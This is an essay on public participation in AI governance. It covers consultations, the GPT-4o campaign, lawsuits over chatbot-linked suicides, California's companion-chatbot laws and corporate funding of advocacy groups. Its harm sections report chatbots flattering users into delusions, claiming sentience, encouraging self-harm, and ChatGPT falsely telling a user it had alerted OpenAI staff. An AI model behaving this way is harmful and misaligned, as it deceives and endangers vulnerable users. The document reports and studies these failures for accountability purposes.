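In January 2026 OpenAI published more of what the participants had said. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents about 15,000 criteria, many in the participants' own words, for judging answers to 986 prompts. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, one man marrying several women, in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral commentary, while others wanted the answer to point out the harm to women. The full dataset keeps both views. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the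 dominant views among the participants. The survey was open only to people who could read English, so probably few women in rural Senegal took part.

Public feedback still has no fixed weight in OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change to the Spec and that staff from across the company approve the final text. Outside comments are one of several things they consider.

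### Meta's community forums

In October 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, held a forum on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, involving 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, talked in small online groups and put questions to experts. They answered the same survey before and after, so the organisers could see whether discussion changed their minds. Afterwards, majorities in all four countries accepted chatbots that seem human, as long as users know they are talking to a machine.

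The forum's conclusions did not bind Meta, and they were too general to settle many practical questions. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from the company's internal rules for chatbots, which had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document's authenticity and removed those passages after the reporter asked about them. Staff could not have used a general opinion about human-like chatbots to decide whether to permit such conversations, but parents shown the actual rule could probably have answered easily.

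### A sample of the public and an organised group

These consultations reach people who would never join a campaign, and they cannot be dominated by whoever has the most free time. The AIDS activists who won committee seats were mostly white, middle-class men, whereas a company can recruit a sample that matches the population. Consultations can also be faster. Konya's took two weeks, while rewriting the kidney rules took ten years. When a company publishes the votes, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, outsiders can see where people disagree and check what the company did about it.

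The company decides what to ask. Anthropic and OpenAI asked how a chatbot should answer, not whether a welfare office should use one or when a model was safe enough to release. The company can also ignore the answers or stop consulting at any time. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the term "participation-washing" for inviting people to take part without giving them real power over the decision. It would be unfair to apply the term to every company survey, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both open about the limits of their consultations.

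The people most affected may also be a tiny part of the public, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. Suppose a proposed principle would harm 2 percent of Americans, spread evenly between the two Polis groups. If all of them vote against it and everyone else votes for it, each group's support is 98 percent and the principle scores 0.96, as high as the most popular statement in the experiment. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which proposes training models on the views of demographically balanced panels, acknowledges that such panels may still miss important viewpoints.

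An organised group can also return with further demands. The Duchenne parents wrote their own draft guidance, and ACT UP went back to officials whenever they offered too little. The 1,002 Americans Anthropic consulted were unorganised and did not know each other, so when the company replaced its constitution in 2026, they had no group to object on their behalf.

### OpenAI's well-being council

Companies also appoint experts to speak about people at risk. In October 2025 OpenAI announced an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Most members were university researchers or clinicians who study mental health, child development or the effects of technology. A family had already sued the company over their teenager's suicide. OpenAI did not appoint anyone to represent such families or users who said ChatGPT had harmed them, and Ars Technica pointed out that the council also had no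 suicide-prevention specialist.

Consulting experts in place of affected people is proxy participation. Experts can often judge better than a grieving parent how common a harm is, and they can tell a company that no evidence supports its safeguards. But a parent who has read their child's conversations with the chatbot knows how the safeguards failed over several months. A company can consult both, as the FDA does by seating a patient beside the scientists on its drug committees.

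OpenAI said from the start that it remained responsible for its own decisions, and neither the survey participants nor the expert council could decide whether ChatGPT would allow erotica. The month the council began work, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would allow it for verified adults, as many survey participants had wanted. According to The Wall Street Journal, the council's members unanimously opposed the plan at a meeting in January 2026. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that children would get past the age checks. OpenAI told them it was going ahead anyway, then shelved the plan in March. The Financial Times reported that staff and investors had objected too, so it is hard to know how much the council contributed.

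### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some users organised without being invited. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-5, and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without warning. Many people were attached to GPT-4o's warm style. Some used it for writing or other work, and others regarded it as a friend or partner. They protested on Reddit and X under the slogan "keep4o", and many threatened to cancel their subscriptions.

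Altman agreed within about a day to restore GPT-4o for paying customers, and later promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal. OpenAI's survey, published the same month, had taken far longer and led to much smaller changes. Syracuse University researcher Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign and found that the loss of choice was an important reason separate complaints became a collective protest about users' rights.

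The victory was temporary. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that just 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Campaigners replied that most users could not have chosen it, because OpenAI offered it only to subscribers. Even 0.1 percent could be several hundred thousand people. The campaigners petitioned and protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision. It said their earlier complaints had influenced the personality of its newer models, so they had gained six more months with GPT-4o and perhaps a friendlier successor.

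Like the AIDS activists, the GPT-4o users were an affected group demanding access to something that others considered dangerous. Their leverage faded sooner, though, because OpenAI needed their subscriptions less as other customers moved to newer models, while AIDS researchers still needed volunteers.

Their case for access was also weaker in one respect. A patient who took ddI mainly risked his own health, and a trial was testing whether the drug worked. OpenAI had no comparable trial to show whether long conversations with GPT-4o helped or harmed lonely people. Some users said the model had kept them alive, while families suing the company said it had encouraged their relatives' suicides. OpenAI could count how many people selected GPT-4o each day, but it could not tell from that count which of them the model was helping.

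## Injured users and bereaved families: evidence, lawsuits and chatbot laws

People harmed by chatbots have organized much as the women injured by Essure did. They found each other online, gathered evidence, sued the companies and asked lawmakers for rules. Nobody had surveyed them or given them a role in decisions. Little more than a year after the first family sued OpenAI over a suicide, California had a law named after the boy who died.

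### The Human Line Project

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. Over the next three weeks the chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the codes protecting the internet. He repeatedly asked it whether he was deluded, and it reassured him. He recovered after describing his discovery to a rival chatbot, which told him it was almost certainly false.

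Brooks then helped start a support group for people with similar experiences. Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old from Quebec, founded the organisation behind it, the Human Line Project. Futurism reports that he started it in the summer of 2025 after a court ordered someone close to him into hospital for weeks following a crisis involving ChatGPT. By January 2026 the group had about 200 members, according to WCBU (2026), an Illinois public radio station. Some had been through what they call a "spiral", and others were friends or relatives of people who had. Their stories included broken marriages, disappearances and deaths. The moderators stress that the group does not replace professional therapy.

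The Human Line is far smaller than the Essure group on Facebook, perhaps because people with delusions do not realize they have been harmed. A woman in pain from an implant knows that something is wrong, but Brooks thought he had made a great discovery. Others like him may join only after they recover, or a relative may join in their place. The group's size is therefore a poor measure of how common the problem is.

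### What the chat logs contain

These users have one advantage over patients because a chatbot keeps a written record of everything it told them. Brooks gave his transcript, about a million words long, to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. Adler ran a sample of more than 200 of ChatGPT's messages through software that OpenAI had helped develop to spot unhealthy conversations. More than 85 percent of the messages showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90 percent affirmed that he was special. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him it had alerted OpenAI's staff, which it had no way of doing. This is a single case, but it suggests that OpenAI could have detected the problem with a tool it already had.

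*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) was a larger study. It analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. Some answered a public survey, and others sent their logs through the Human Line Project, which removed names first. The researchers read samples of the logs and listed 28 things to look for, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. A language model then checked every message against the list. It matched the researchers' majority verdict on 78 percent of the 560 messages they labelled themselves to test it.

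The chatbots flattered or agreed with their users in more than 70 percent of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in about 21 percent. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long on average. One of the 19 users took their own life. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of these cases, and encouraged or helped the user to self-harm in about 10 percent. When users expressed violent thoughts about other people, the chatbot encouraged them a third of the time. (One passage of the paper gives 17 percent, but that seems to be the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.)

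The study has no comparison group and excludes logs that showed no sign of delusion, so it can't establish how often chatbots cause delusions or whether they flatter ordinary users just as much. Romantic messages might be a result of long conversations rather than a cause. But the study shows how the chatbots behaved when people were in serious trouble, and a 10 percent failure rate with suicidal users is alarming however rare such users are.

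Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, but *DelusionEval* (2026) found that current chatbots still showed the behaviours associated with delusional spirals. It gave them 677 conversation histories, taken from the transcripts of 18 users, and checked how they continued each one.

### No official place to report harm

Women injured by Essure could report their symptoms to the FDA, but no American agency runs a comparable system for general-purpose chatbots. A user who recovers from a delusion can complain to the company, call a journalist or hire a lawyer, but nobody counts these cases.

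The companies could do this counting much better than a drug maker because they hold the conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Many of them may have been ill before they started using ChatGPT, so the figure does not measure harm, and only OpenAI can investigate further. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful incidents with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases that might reveal early warning signs. For now, independent researchers depend on volunteers, whom Moore and colleagues had to recruit through a support group.

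### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A lawsuit can give families part of what a reporting system would, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, brought the first prominent case in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented personalities. She alleged that the app had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship, and that its makers had designed it to keep children hooked without protecting those in distress. She sued the developer, Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had business ties to the company.

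The defendants argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and allowed most of the case to continue. She also treated the app as a product, at least for claims about its design. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes that ruling as important for later cases.

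In January 2026 the companies settled with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. A settlement spares a family years in court, and she was entitled to take it. But no appeal court ruled on the free-speech question, and the public did not see the evidence a trial would have produced. Character.AI had by then stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuits and publicity may have led to that change, which no court had ordered.

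### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Matthew and Maria Raine of California sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the family's lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him specific information about methods. The family says that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of using technology to block requests for copyrighted material but choosing not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

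OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had thought about suicide before he used it, and that he broke the company's terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18. The first point is a serious defense because it means a safeguard was working as designed, but it also casts the most doubt on the company's safeguards in general. If a chatbot can refer someone to a crisis line 100 times and then carry on the same conversation, the referral is not enough. Several people in the chat-log study went through repeated crises in the same way.

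In February 2026 a California court grouped the Raine case with eleven others under one judge in San Francisco. By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a family must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, to which those rules don't apply. If OpenAI wins this point, the families can still sue for negligence, which is usually harder to prove because they have to show what a reasonable company would have done differently.

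OpenAI is using other defences in a Florida case over a mass shooting at a university. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. These defences are weaker in the suicide cases, where the person in danger was the user.

One of the newest plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon. His son Mathias, who was 15, had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork and questions about his faith. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes a gentle boy who took up painting before he died in April 2026. The family alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and did not end the conversation when Mathias said he was suicidal. The Lebanese police examined his devices, but the family told reporters that they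 learned nothing for three months. Habib eventually reached an American legal charity, Tech Justice Law. An official reporting system would have let him report what happened before he found a lawyer.

### The state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states coordinated and share lawyers but filed separately, so nine state courts will consider similar claims.

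The complaints mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, or helped with suicide or violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and of using flattery and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states.

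A state that sues over misleading claims generally does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case. It may also win an order that changes the product for everyone. But the attorneys general answer to voters rather than to the families, and could settle on terms the families dislike. They have also added complaints of their own, such as poor tax advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes. A few months earlier, Meta had settled similar claims about teenagers and social media, which may have encouraged the states to try again.

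### California's bills of 2025

Lawmakers can act without waiting for a verdict. In 2025, California passed SB 243, its first law on companion chatbots. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users in danger to a crisis service. For users they know are minors, they must also remind them every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

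Late amendments to the bill removed a ban on reward schemes that encourage compulsive use and a duty to report how often chatbots themselves brought up suicide. California's paediatricians and Common Sense Media, a large child-safety group, withdrew their support because they thought the bill had become too weak. Garcia, who had campaigned for the bill, still welcomed the law. From July 2027, companies must send the state yearly counts of referrals to crisis services, but not of injuries.

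The same groups preferred a second bill, AB 1064. It would have prohibited companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexual conversations with them. Since no developer can guarantee what a language model will write, companies might have had to exclude minors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for that reason in October 2025. In his veto message, which the California Legislature reproduces, he called the interactions "abhorrent" but said the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them away from it. He promised to work on a new bill.

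### Adam's Law

The new bill, SB 1119, drew on a ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had proposed together and then dropped. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies whose companion chatbots are open to children under 18 to:

- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and take reasonable measures to reduce them
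- submit to independent audits of their compliance
- have a documented protocol for a child in crisis
- limit children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, with notifications off and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations restricted
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest, flattering a child excessively or discouraging them from talking to an adult.

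Only a parent can change the defaults. If the company finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a linked parent, unless that would put the child in serious danger, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. After a death or serious self-harm linked to the chatbot, the company must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. That would help families like the Raines, whose case depends on such records.

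After changes over the summer, the final text gave the campaigners somewhat less than the June draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

| Subject | June draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of harm from the public | To the company, which must let people see other reports, and to a system run by the state | To the company |
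| Audit reports | Always go to the attorney general | Go to the attorney general only on request, for cause |
| Alerts to parents | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any harm the law covers | As soon as practicable, for an imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, with a crisis line as an alternative |
| Testing the safety controls on children and parents | Every year | Every two years |

The loss of the state reporting system matters most, because it would have been the closest equivalent to the FDA's reports on Essure. A company that receives all the complaints about its own chatbot can see a pattern before anyone else does, and the new law does not require it to publish what it finds. The campaigners did win audits, which SB 243 lacks, and the right of an injured child, or a parent acting for the child, to sue. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had called the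 rules burdensome and too prescriptive.

Companies must check that representative children and parents can find and use the controls, a requirement that resembles the EU's leaflet test. But the Californian law sets no pass mark. It also does not require companies to consult bereaved families about the risk assessment. A company must name any child-safety organisation or expert it consulted on new ways of testing for harm, but it can comply without consulting any.

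Adults get much less protection than children. Unless a company gives many of the child protections to everyone, which lets it avoid checking ages, an adult in Brooks's position is covered by little more than the notice that a chatbot is not human and the crisis protocol from SB 243. The only four people in the chat-log study who gave their details were aged 30 to 55. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots should not claim sentience or express romantic interest to anyone, but California has adopted this idea only for children.

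### Congress and the attempts to override state laws

Families have also testified before Congress. On 16 September 2025, Matthew Raine, Megan Garcia and a Texas mother who did not give her name appeared before a Senate subcommittee. Raine said that a homework helper had turned into a confidant and then a "suicide coach". OpenAI responded the same day, announcing that it would try to estimate users' ages and try to contact the parents of teenagers who seemed suicidal. It introduced parental controls two weeks later. Some of the senators then introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

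Congress could also undo what families had won in the states. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban after state officials, child-safety groups and others objected. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them.

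Technology companies have a reasonable argument for a single national standard, since 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow, particularly for small firms. But overriding state laws without a strong federal law would leave no rule at all. Trump's order said that the proposed law should not displace state protections for children. If Congress followed that plan, Adam's Law could survive, but states might be unable to protect adults from delusional spirals. Adults who believed that a chatbot was conscious lack the moral authority that makes politicians of both parties hesitate to oppose parents who have lost a child.

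### Whether tragic cases make good rules

Lawmakers who have just heard a father describe his son's death will find it hard to ask how many teenagers the same chatbot has helped. Some studies do find benefits. In a randomised trial cited by Moore and colleagues, adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a chatbot built for therapy than people on a waiting list did. This suggests that a rule keeping everyone away from chatbots would deprive some people of help, though it does not show that ChatGPT is safe for a suicidal 16-year-old. The lost help would be hard to see, because teenagers who would have felt better after a conversation would not know what they had missed and so would not testify about it.

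Chatbot limits could also backfire, as the FDA's antidepressant warnings may have, if they cut off a lonely teenager at night and the teenager then talks to nobody.

Still, the objection applies to some rules much more than others. Nobody needs a national average to decide that a chatbot should not encourage a child to self-harm, just as regulators did not need to know how many women took valproate before warning them that it could injure a baby. The requirement that companies assess risks and submit to audits is also hard to fault, because it would produce the evidence that critics say is missing. The time limits are more doubtful. I can find no argument for choosing two hours a day over one or three, and a limit on total time treats homework help the same as a romance with an invented character.

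### Age checks and parental alerts

Any law that treats children differently requires companies to work out who is a child. Digital rights groups object that strict age checks make people hand over identity documents, which hackers can steal, and discourage people from asking about private matters. California's version is milder, because the company normally relies on an age range from the phone's operating system or app store. That protects privacy better, but a child who set up the phone with a false birth date will pass as an adult.

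Alerts to parents raise a more painful problem. The Raines say that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family, and an alert might have given them a chance to save him. But some teenagers are in distress because of their parents. A teenager whose father would throw him out for being gay may have told a chatbot about his sexuality but nobody at home. The law makes an exception for children whom an alert would endanger, but a company often cannot know what a child's father is like. The teenager may also stop confiding in the chatbot once he reads the required notice that it might inform his parents.

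False alarms make this worse. In the chat-log study, people confirmed 69 of the 81 messages that software flagged as suicidal, which is a good result. But those users were in unusual distress, and the same software would do worse among ordinary teenagers. Suppose 1,000 out of a million young users are in immediate danger, and a detector catches 900 of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It would produce 9,990 false alarms, so only about one alert in twelve would be right. A false alarm may lead only to an awkward conversation if the parent is frightened, but a violent parent might hurt the child.

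The final law handles this better than the June draft. It reserves alerts to parents for imminent danger, and it lets the company connect the child to a crisis line instead, where a trained person can ask about the child's home before anyone calls a parent. Some families may see that choice as a loophole, since a company could always pick the crisis line and never tell them. Teenagers who fear their parents have had less chance to argue the other side, because testifying at a public hearing would reveal to their parents what they wanted to keep private.

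## Who pays for advocacy, and whom it represents

While Adam Raine's parents were suing OpenAI, the company helped promote the ballot measure that led to Adam's Law. Several child-safety groups that lent their names to the campaign later said they had not known who was paying for it. Patient organisations have faced similar questions about funding for decades, because drug companies fund most of the large ones.

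### How company money shapes a patient group

Company funding affects which patient groups survive more than what they believe. The Duchenne parents who campaigned for eteplirsen wanted it for their sons, and would have wanted it whoever paid for their conferences. But suppose two groups represent people with the same disease, and one wants faster approval of a new drug while the other wants more home nurses. The drug's maker gives the first group $200,000 a year, and nobody funds the second. After five years, the first has staff and an office that journalists call, while the second may have closed. An official who asks what patients want will then hear mostly about the drug, even though nobody has changed their mind.

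*Exposing drug industry funding of UK patient organisations* (Ozieranski, Rickard and Mulinari, 2019) found that drug companies gave UK patient organisations £57 million between 2012 and 2016, much of it to groups for a few commercially important conditions such as cancer.

Money can also keep a group quiet. A director who depends on a company's grant knows that complaining about the price of its drug could put the grant at risk, and can campaign on other issues instead. Such silence is hard to study because a group that avoids a subject leaves no statement to analyse.

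*Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy et al., 2017) examined the 104 American patient advocacy organisations with annual revenue of at least $7.5 million. At least 83 percent took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and at least 39 percent had a current or former industry executive on the board. Only 12 percent had published a policy on conflicts of interest affecting the organisation as a whole.

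Rose and colleagues surveyed a wider range of groups for *Patient Advocacy Organizations, Industry Funding, and Conflicts of Interest*. The 289 leaders who gave usable replies ran groups with a median income of about $299,000. Two-thirds of the groups that answered the funding question took money from companies of some kind, but only 12 percent got more than half their income that way. Only 8 percent of leaders said they felt pressure to make their positions fit a donor's interests. This is somewhat reassuring, but leaders may not notice such pressure or want to admit it, and donors that choose groups that already agree with them don't need to apply any.

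### Whether funded groups take their sponsors' side

The systematic review *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (Fabbri et al., 2020) covered 26 studies. In the four that compared groups' funding with their positions on controversial issues, the funded groups generally supported their sponsors' interests. All 26 studies looked at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether money changed a group's position or went to groups that already held it. The difference may matter little to an official reading the submissions, because either way the company has helped one side get more attention.

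Some claims about funding are weaker than they sound. In 2016 the consumer group Public Citizen reported that about three-quarters of the patient groups opposing a plan to change how Medicare paid for certain drugs had received industry money. But according to figures from 2017, at least two-thirds of all patient groups take industry money, so a random selection of groups might have shown a similar share.

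Lin and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by comparing funded and unfunded groups among 158 organisations that commented on federal advice that doctors prescribe fewer opioids for chronic pain. Groups with money from opioid makers were more likely to oppose the advice than groups with no industry funding.

Company funding also affects who speaks at the FDA. Abola and Prasad (2016) studied 103 public speakers at meetings of the agency's cancer-drug advisers from 2009 to 2014 and found that roughly three in ten had financial ties to the drug's maker. McCoy and colleagues later found that speakers with such ties at meetings on painkillers and anaesthetics were more likely to support approval. Many of these speakers had probably benefited from the drug and were sincere. But a company has no reason to pay for the travel of patients whom its drug made worse, and patients who died cannot testify.

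### Even the Score

Flibanserin is a daily pill for women distressed by low sexual desire. The FDA rejected it in 2010 and again in 2013, because the benefit was small and the drug could cause fainting and sleepiness. In 2014 a campaign called Even the Score accused the agency of sexism, saying that men had 26 approved drugs for sexual problems and women had none. Its backers included women's and medical organisations, along with Sprout Pharmaceuticals, which owned flibanserin, and two other companies developing sexual medicines.

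The complaint drew on a real history of doctors dismissing women's symptoms, which the women at the 1970 pill hearings would have recognised. But the count was misleading because it included many brands of testosterone, which the FDA had approved for men whose bodies make too little of the hormone. The agency had not approved any drug for low desire in men either.

Members of Congress wrote to the FDA, and tens of thousands of people signed a petition. In June 2015, after women testified about their marriages and their loss of desire, FDA advisers voted 18 to 6 to approve flibanserin if its maker, Sprout, took steps to manage the risks. By then Sprout had added safety studies but had not run a new trial of whether the drug worked. In one of the safety studies, on drinking alcohol with flibanserin, 23 of the 25 participants were men.

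The FDA approved the drug that August, with a boxed warning about alcohol. Two days later another company, Valeant, agreed to buy Sprout for about $1 billion. In a 2016 review of eight trials with 5,914 women, Jaspers and colleagues found that women taking flibanserin had about one more satisfying sexual encounter every two months than women taking a placebo. Few women bought the drug at first, and in 2017 Valeant handed the business back to Sprout's former shareholders.

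No one can say whether the FDA would have approved flibanserin without the campaign. Some of the women who testified had found that the drug helped them, and they were entitled to say so. The National Women's Health Network, which takes no money from drug companies, opposed approval because of the drug's risks and small benefit. Officials therefore heard from women on both sides, but only the side favoring approval had a drug company's funding.

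### Disclosure, caps and refusal

The Even the Score campaign named its corporate backers, and doing so did not weaken it much. Many groups disclose less. Fabbri and colleagues found that only 27 percent of organisations with industry funding said so on their websites. Their review also includes two studies of submissions to government consultations, which found disclosure rates of 0 and 91 percent. The difference seemed to come from whether the agency required disclosure.

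American law requires drug and device companies to report payments to doctors, but not to patient groups. France requires companies to report both. In Britain, the industry's own code requires companies to publish what they give patient groups, but their figures often don't match those in the groups' accounts.

Compulsory declaration rules can still leave out relevant payments. Mandeville and colleagues (2019) studied 53 patient organisations that advised NICE, which decides which treatments the health service in England should fund. In the year of their advice or the year before, 38 of them had taken money from the maker of the treatment or a competitor. NICE's committees knew about 21 percent of these interests. In most of the other cases, NICE's rules had not required the organisation to declare them.

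Some groups cap the share of their income that can come from companies, and a few, such as Breast Cancer Action, refuse company money altogether. A cap has to be low to make much difference, since a limit of half would affect only about one in eight of the groups Rose and colleagues surveyed.

Most groups reply that they could not afford to refuse company money. Among the groups in the survey that took it, the median amount was $50,000, perhaps the cost of one junior employee. For a group with few members and a rare disease, that employee may be the only person answering the telephone. Government grants could replace the money, but then the group would depend on the officials it is supposed to criticise. The British valproate mothers and the American women with Essure began with little more than their own time and the internet. They were angry enough to work for nothing, but it is hard to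 run a helpline for 20 years with unpaid volunteers.

### The merged ballot measure

In California, campaigners can bypass the legislature by collecting enough signatures to put a proposed law to the voters. Common Sense Media filed such a measure in October 2025, nine days after Governor Newsom vetoed the chatbot bill it had supported. The measure would have barred minors from using certain chatbots, banned smartphones during the school day and set fixed damages for people harmed by chatbots or social media, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed the vetoed bill, filed a much milder measure in December. It mainly required companies to tell minors they were talking to an AI and to have a protocol on suicide. Redwood City Pulse's *OpenAI, children's advocates join forces on initiative to protect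 kids from chatbots* (2026) reports that critics called OpenAI's measure a manipulative attempt to block stronger protections.

On 9 January 2026 the two organisations dropped their rival measures and announced a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the text. The joint measure required age checks, parental controls and independent safety audits, none of which appeared in Ballotpedia's summary of OpenAI's original measure. It no longer included the school smartphone ban or the fixed damages.

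Both sides had something to gain. Common Sense Media had just lost a bill to a veto and faced an expensive contest against a rich opponent. Its founder, Jim Steyer, said he would use any strategy that got protections into law. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust was important for the company's "societal license to be able to operate". Drug companies have similar reasons for working with patient groups but rarely state them so openly.

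Other advocates had not taken part in the talks. On 4 February Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026), writing for eight organisations that included Mothers Against Media Addiction and Children Now, sent legislators a detailed list of objections:

- The measure defined "severe harms" as significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, which left out mental distress.
- Only the attorney general could enforce it, with penalties of $1,000 per violation or $10,000 for a wilful one. It also appeared to block class actions over harm that AI caused to children.
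- The public could not see the audit reports.
- A company had to alert a parent only if its system determined that a child "will" suffer severe harm, and the company could decide that an alert was not in the child's interest.
- Legislators would need a two-thirds majority to change the law, and only in ways that furthered its purposes.

The last point may explain why a company would want to put even a fairly strict measure on the ballot. John Bennett, who led one of the eight organisations, told KQED that lawmakers could not return in a year or two to deal with new dangers, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. He also thought Common Sense Media had settled too early, since campaigners usually file a very strong measure and then use it to bargain with the legislature. Common Sense Media answered that the measure would still be the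 strongest youth AI safety law in the country. Even if that was true in January, the measure could have become a problem later if it stopped California from passing a stronger law.

### The coalition that OpenAI paid for

The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition is a committee set up to promote the measure. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), which the company filed with the state in January, shows that the committee's registered name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". The form does not record what OpenAI paid. In April the San Francisco Standard reported that the company was the coalition's only funder. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*.

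The coalition was much less open with the groups it approached. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026), an article on a privacy-software company's blog, summarises the Standard's findings. Emails in February described the measure as sponsored by Common Sense Media, and OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer. The campaign then put the measure on hold and turned to lobbying the legislature. In March the coalition asked groups to endorse general principles on child safety, without mentioning OpenAI in its emails, on its home page or in its list of members.

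The coalition listed 14 member organisations when it launched publicly on 17 March. Two left after learning of OpenAI's role, and another first heard of it from the Standard's reporter. One non-profit leader said the discovery left "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading". Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, had found out beforehand and declined to join. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Golin told the Standard he did not want OpenAI to write its own rules for dealing with children. Tom Lyon, who studies corporate political influence at the University of Michigan, said the website fitted the "classic definition of astroturfing", which means presenting a paid campaign as a grassroots one.

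OpenAI's name appeared in the state's records on the committee, but a small charity asked to endorse child safety has little reason to search campaign-finance filings, just as a patient has little reason to read a charity's accounts. The emails should have disclosed OpenAI's involvement. The news media did not always make the relationship clear either. Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* relays a local television report that presented the company as joining the coalition.

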